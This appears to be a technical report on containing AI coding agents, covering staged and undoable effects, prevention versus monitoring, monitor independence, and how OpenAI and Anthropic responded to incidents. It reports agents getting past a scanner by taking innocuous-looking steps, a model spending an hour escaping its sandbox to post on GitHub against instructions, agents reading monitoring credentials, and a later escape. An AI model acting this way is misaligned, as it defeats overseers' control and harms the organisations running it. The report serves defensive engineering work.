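Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem whose journal can undo an agent's changes. The journal in an ordinary filesystem mainly repairs the disk's structure after a crash and does not keep old versions of files. YoloFS stages every change until the user commits it. After each command, it gives the agent a list of the files that changed and, by default, takes a snapshot that the agent can return to later. Reading and writing a large file was at most 2% slower than on the ordinary filesystem.

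YoloFS was tested with 11 routine-looking commands that had hidden destructive effects, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 cases and prompted the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in 8 cases. In the remaining 3, it treated the changes as normal, but they were still staged, so the user could reject them.

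YoloFS cannot undo an agent's reading of a password, so it uses ordinary interception for files in sensitive places, asking the user before the agent reads them.

### Where holding and undoing become difficult

#### Services that have to answer first

A stand-in reply is enough only if the agent does not need the real one. Kairos treats any request to fetch a web page or package as needing a real answer, so it decides whether to allow these requests before sending them. Even when a stand-in reply is possible, it can cause problems later in the task. On AgentDyn, tasks under attack that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

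*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides effects by whether they can be undone. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The agent needs real confirmations from the companies, so Atomix makes the bookings immediately and cancels them if the plan fails, possibly for a fee. It holds the email until the bookings are final. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, Atomix sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. This works only if someone has labelled the email tool as irreversible. If the label were wrong, Atomix would send the email immediately.

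Tools are hard to label correctly. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own draft labels for 481 tools with labels derived from the tools' built-in descriptions, and the two sets differed on 118. Either set may contain errors.

The upload in the running example is one of the effects that cannot be delayed. The agent sends the error log to get a diagnosis, which a stand-in reply would not contain. So a safeguard has to find the key in the log before the upload.

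#### Effects that others see before a rollback

If the agent deletes the table at 10:00 and someone restores it at 10:05, customers' orders may have failed in between. Another program may have found no customers and cancelled the day's deliveries. Restoring the table does not reinstate those deliveries. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for bookings that Atomix makes and then cancels, because the hotel and other customers can see them in the meantime.

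Compensation can also fail. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that have acted on the same data. A restart can also make an agent repeat a completed action, such as a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

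Holding an effect back avoids early exposure, but the outside world may change before the effect is released. For example, a colleague might edit a source file while the agent's version is still staged. The check then has to compare the agent's version with the current file, and the system has to prevent changes to that file between the check and the release. Otherwise, the TOCTOU flaw returns at the commit.

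#### Backups that the agent can reach

Git keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where an agent can delete or overwrite it. YoloFS prevents this by running the agent inside the staged filesystem and not letting the agent's programs commit changes or alter the rules.

The agent should not improvise the recovery either. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error. Software that holds back an agent's effects can discard its own staged copy without working out which files to delete.

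### When a late check can contain an agent

For each effect *e* that matters, let *t*(*e*) be the time by which the check and any response are complete, and *f*(*e*) the time after which nobody can reliably reverse the effect. A late check can contain the agent if

*t*(*e*) < *f*(*e*) for every such effect.

A faster watcher makes *t*(*e*) earlier, but it is often easier to make *f*(*e*) later by holding the effect or keeping a good backup. The developer who took 46 minutes to respond to the deleted table would have had ample time if Railway's 48-hour hold had covered the database. For the leaked key, *f*(*e*) is the moment the key reaches the outside server.

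The condition covers every effect that matters, so all of those effects must pass through the mechanism that holds or records them. YoloFS stages file changes but does not hold network requests. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stages local changes and keeps outgoing messages in an outbox. It can roll back only changes made through channels it supports. If a tool uses another channel, the system either blocks it or records that the effect has escaped its control, which does not contain the effect.

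Even Kairos leaves one path open, because it logs traffic to the company that runs the agent's model without holding it. The agent could not work if that traffic were held. Hempel and colleagues assume that the company does not cooperate with an attacker, but in the Cowork case files left through the company's own service without its cooperation. Kairos would need an additional rule for this path, such as Anthropic's check that each request carries the right session token.

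The check must also be correct, since a harmful effect does as much damage when released late as when allowed immediately. Holding an effect can make the check easier because the actual result is visible before release. In one of Cordon's tests, a clean-up command stayed within its permitted folder but would have deleted an unusually large number of files. Cordon counted the staged deletions and discarded them all. A similar limit could have stopped the alleged deletion of 48,000 files without anyone having to react within 100 seconds. It would not help in the running example, which involves only a single table.

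A company can test whether it can reliably reverse an effect before it relies on being able to. Waghmare and Sufi recommend writing down what is saved, who may restore it, how, and under what conditions. For the customer table, the company could restore last night's backup to a spare server, using only the rights and files that would remain if the agent had deleted everything it could reach.

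## Dividing the work between prevention and monitoring

Once a company knows which effects it can reliably reverse, it can decide whether to forbid each kind of action, check each request before it runs, hold the effect for a later check, or allow the action and log it.

### Assigning a control to each kind of action

The choice between prevention and monitoring depends on whether someone can undo the effect, how quickly the harm happens, and how easily a rule or reviewer can recognise a harmful request.

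| Kind of action | Can someone undo it? | Speed of harm | Ease of judging | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files in a copy of the project, running tests without network access | Yes | Slow | Hard, because most edits look alike | Allow and log |
| Moving edits into the real project, deleting many files | Yes, with a good backup | Fast | Easier once the result is visible | Hold |
| Sending an email, publishing a package | No | Immediate | Easier at the end of the task | Hold |
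| Downloading a package, uploading a file to get an answer | No | Immediate | Fairly easy with a list of packages or a search for keys | Check first |
| Reading cloud keys, deleting customer data, changing the monitor or its logs | Rarely | Immediate | Hard, and a repair seldom needs it | Forbid |

Harm is fast if it happens before the company can respond. Almost everything an agent does is fast compared with the 46 minutes the developer took to stop the agent. A company that can automatically stop an agent within seconds could allow and log some actions that the developer would have to hold.

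Whether to check an action first also depends on how good the check is. Let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful actions that the check misses, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it refuses. Let *L* be the loss from a harmful action after any undo, and *c* the cost of a wrong refusal. Leaving aside the cost of running the check, it is worthwhile if

*p* × (1 − *m*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*.

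Suppose that 1% of actions are harmful. With Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's auto mode (*m* = 17%, *f* = 0.4%), the check is worth using if *L* is more than about half of *c*. If the check refused half of all harmless actions, *L* would have to be more than about 60 times *c*. An edit that the developer can undo in seconds has a very small *L*, so a log is usually enough.

The company has to assign these controls before it knows which action will go wrong. It can set a rule for editing source files, but not for editing the wrong source file. In the running example, the assignment could look like this:

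| Act | Control | What monitoring adds |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Overwriting a source file | Allow and log edits in a copy, and hold them until the developer has reviewed them | A list of changed files, which makes the unrelated one easier to find |
| (b) Deleting a database table | Forbid it with a read-only database account | A record of the refused attempt, which tells the developer that the agent misunderstood the table |
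| (c) Sending out a credential | Forbid access to the key, and check every upload for keys | An alarm if anyone uses the key from an unfamiliar place, so that the company can revoke it |

### What monitoring can find that interception misses

An interceptor can track earlier actions, which it must do to enforce the rule against sending data after reading a secret. But someone has to specify the pattern of actions in advance, and the interceptor has to allow or block each action while the agent waits. An after-the-fact monitor can spend minutes on a whole session or compare the sessions of many agents.

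OpenAI reports that during its internal use of a long-running model, a scanner blocked the model's first attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task. The model then continued with steps that each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI later added a monitor for whole sequences of actions, which can pause such a session and ask the user to look.

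Monitoring can also reveal that a boundary has failed. When an agent finds a way around an interceptor, the interceptor receives no request, so its own log looks normal. In another case, OpenAI had told the same model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The model spent an hour getting past its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub.

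OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. After discovering the failure, OpenAI could respond but could not make the result private again.

Finally, records help people find what to fix. After the July incident, OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Part of the remedy is therefore to change the tasks and the training rather than the sandbox. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

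### Isolation makes monitoring harder

A strong boundary that contains an agent can also hide its activity from monitoring. Anthropic explains that Claude Cowork's whole virtual machine appears as a single opaque process to the security software on an employee's computer. The software cannot distinguish an agent compiling a program from one searching every file for passwords.

If administrators fetched Cowork's event logs once an hour, they could first examine an event 30 minutes after it happened, on average. That would be soon enough to restore a deleted table that is held for 48 hours, but far too late to stop an upload.

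A monitor inside the machine can observe all of the agent's processes, but an agent that gains control of the machine could switch the monitor off or falsify its reports. A monitor outside is harder for the agent to reach, but it records only what enters or leaves the machine. A company can combine the two by having a sensor inside the machine send each event immediately to storage outside it, and comparing these events with the network proxy's records. If the proxy records an upload that the sensor never reported, something is wrong with the sensor.

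Anthropic has sometimes given up isolation for visibility. One reason it moved locally installed tools out of Cowork's virtual machine was that they were harder to audit there. In other cases it uses isolation to reduce the need for supervision. Its ready-made development container for Claude Code lets the agent run unattended, without approval of each action. This is reasonable if the container holds nothing valuable and has few exits, but the exits still need a monitor.

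### What a dependable monitor needs

The agent's programs may add events to the log, but they should not have permission to change or delete them. The agent also must not be able to access the monitoring system's credentials. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read some monitoring credentials along with hundreds of other secrets.

**Independence from the controls it checks.** Suppose that a sandbox fails in 1% of runs and that the monitor misses 5% of these failures. If the two are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 2,000. If a tenth of the sandbox failures also disable the monitor, for example because both depend on the same server, the share rises to

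0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.145%,

or about one run in 690. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. It also warns that agents may attack the controls themselves.

**Authority to stop work.** An alarm is of little use if the person who receives it cannot pause the agent or does not know whether they are allowed to. After the incident, OpenAI planned to decide in advance who can pause a run, isolate a system and approve a restart. A small company could let anyone on call stop any agent and require a second person to restart it.

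A broken monitor produces no alarms, so it can look the same as a quiet day. The company can send a harmless test event every few minutes and pause the agent if the monitor does not report it. Like Control Room, this arrangement fails closed. But a pause halfway through a series of database changes could leave the data inconsistent, so related changes should be in one transaction that the database can roll back.

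OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task requires, such as a fake cloud key. Hardly any harmless run would try to use the key, so an alarm would be much stronger evidence than an alarm about reading an error log. Anthropic used a related method after its February exercise, when staff discussed the harmful instructions in an internal chat that some agents could read. They added a unique string to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked it up. A tripwire detects only agents that touch it, so it would not have prevented the mistaken upload in the running example.

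### OpenAI's redesigned research environment

OpenAI has changed both the boundary and the monitoring since July 2026. High-risk or untrusted code written by a model must now run in a virtual-machine sandbox. Separate layers at the sandbox and in the wider computing cluster restrict its network access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the design should prevent a single compromised workload or service from opening a path to the internet or other internal networks. In July, a compromised package service had opened such a path. OpenAI's August plan was to isolate, restrict or replace such services.

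At first, OpenAI only restricted internet access. Its August plan let high-risk work use stored copies of web pages where necessary, and allowed live access for other research case by case. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the research model escaped on September 20 through a configuration error, which monitors detected. The pause that followed lasted until October 1.

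In October, OpenAI decided to stop giving its most capable models internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that outside experts had called for a similar measure in July, saying that tests of such models may need fully isolated environments.

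OpenAI also has teams of its own models try to escape. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These findings are good evidence that the tests are worth running, but they don't show how many weaknesses remain, an objection Anderson made to such tests in 1972. Repeating the tests is still useful because the environment keeps changing, and an apparently unrelated change can open a gap.

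In August, OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to every use of its Astra models with tools. By November, EconoTimes reports, monitors tracked all activity by frontier research models and every internal use of models with tools. If a research model reaches the internet, the system now alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* relies mainly on sandboxes during the research stage and on close monitoring once employees start to use a model. Employees can let the model reach the internet and company systems after tests of its behaviour and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. A company that uses coding agents for ordinary work is closer to this second stage. It can rarely isolate the agents completely, so it needs narrow permissions and checks on the remaining connections.

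### Anthropic's emphasis on hard limits

Anthropic recommends building limits into the environment first and steering the model's behaviour second. It bases this mainly on two cases in which the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect: the harmful instructions that an employee passed on and the upload through Cowork's approved destination.

OpenAI describes monitoring, alignment and security measures as three safeguards that reinforce one another. Its approach differs from Anthropic's less than it sounds, because OpenAI has tightened its boundaries considerably and Anthropic also uses models to check actions. Anthropic is also describing products that often run on customers' computers, while OpenAI is mostly describing research systems that it controls and can pause.

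Steering can have a large effect. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that running its models with the harness and instructions from its products could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the roughly 700 agents that joined the July attack. Agents shared credentials and methods, so even a few could have done serious damage. This supports Anthropic's order of priorities, although a hard limit can't prevent harm done through an action it permits.

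### What containment costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them, though the figure varies widely between workloads. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* calls this a substantial "compute tax". The figure may be lower for a company that monitors only the riskier actions.

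The delays were probably more expensive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The September pause added 11 days, and EconoTimes reports that stricter evidence requirements also slow releases. Some of the delay came from repairing weak containment under pressure, which a company might avoid by building the controls earlier.

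Anthropic compares the drawbacks of its three arrangements but gives no figures for time or money. Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay but relies on users who understand shell commands. Cowork's virtual machine doesn't require that knowledge, but it has to start a complete operating system.

### Which measures have results

Published evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from the companies that built the safeguards.

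| Measure | Status | Evidence about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of whole sessions | In use | Caught considerably more unwanted actions when OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring of reasoning | In use | Retrospective tests on the July incident |
| OpenAI's containment tests | In use | Found weaknesses in the new environment |
| OpenAI's training without live internet access | In use | Too recent for a long record |
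| Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code | In use | 84% fewer permission prompts, which does not measure harm prevented |
| OpenAI's automatic shutdown | In use when a research model reaches the internet; in August, full automation for severe cases was still a goal | Too recent for a long record |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Planned | None yet |

The replay is the most direct test of a monitor in this table. OpenAI judged every action the new safeguards missed to be low severity, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the first weeks after restoring access. But it gave no detection rate, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in the replay. The first version was also deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

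A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new abilities can emerge with each generation of models. For a coding agent, a modest version could list every effect the company wants to prevent, the control meant to stop it, and the date and result of that control's last test.
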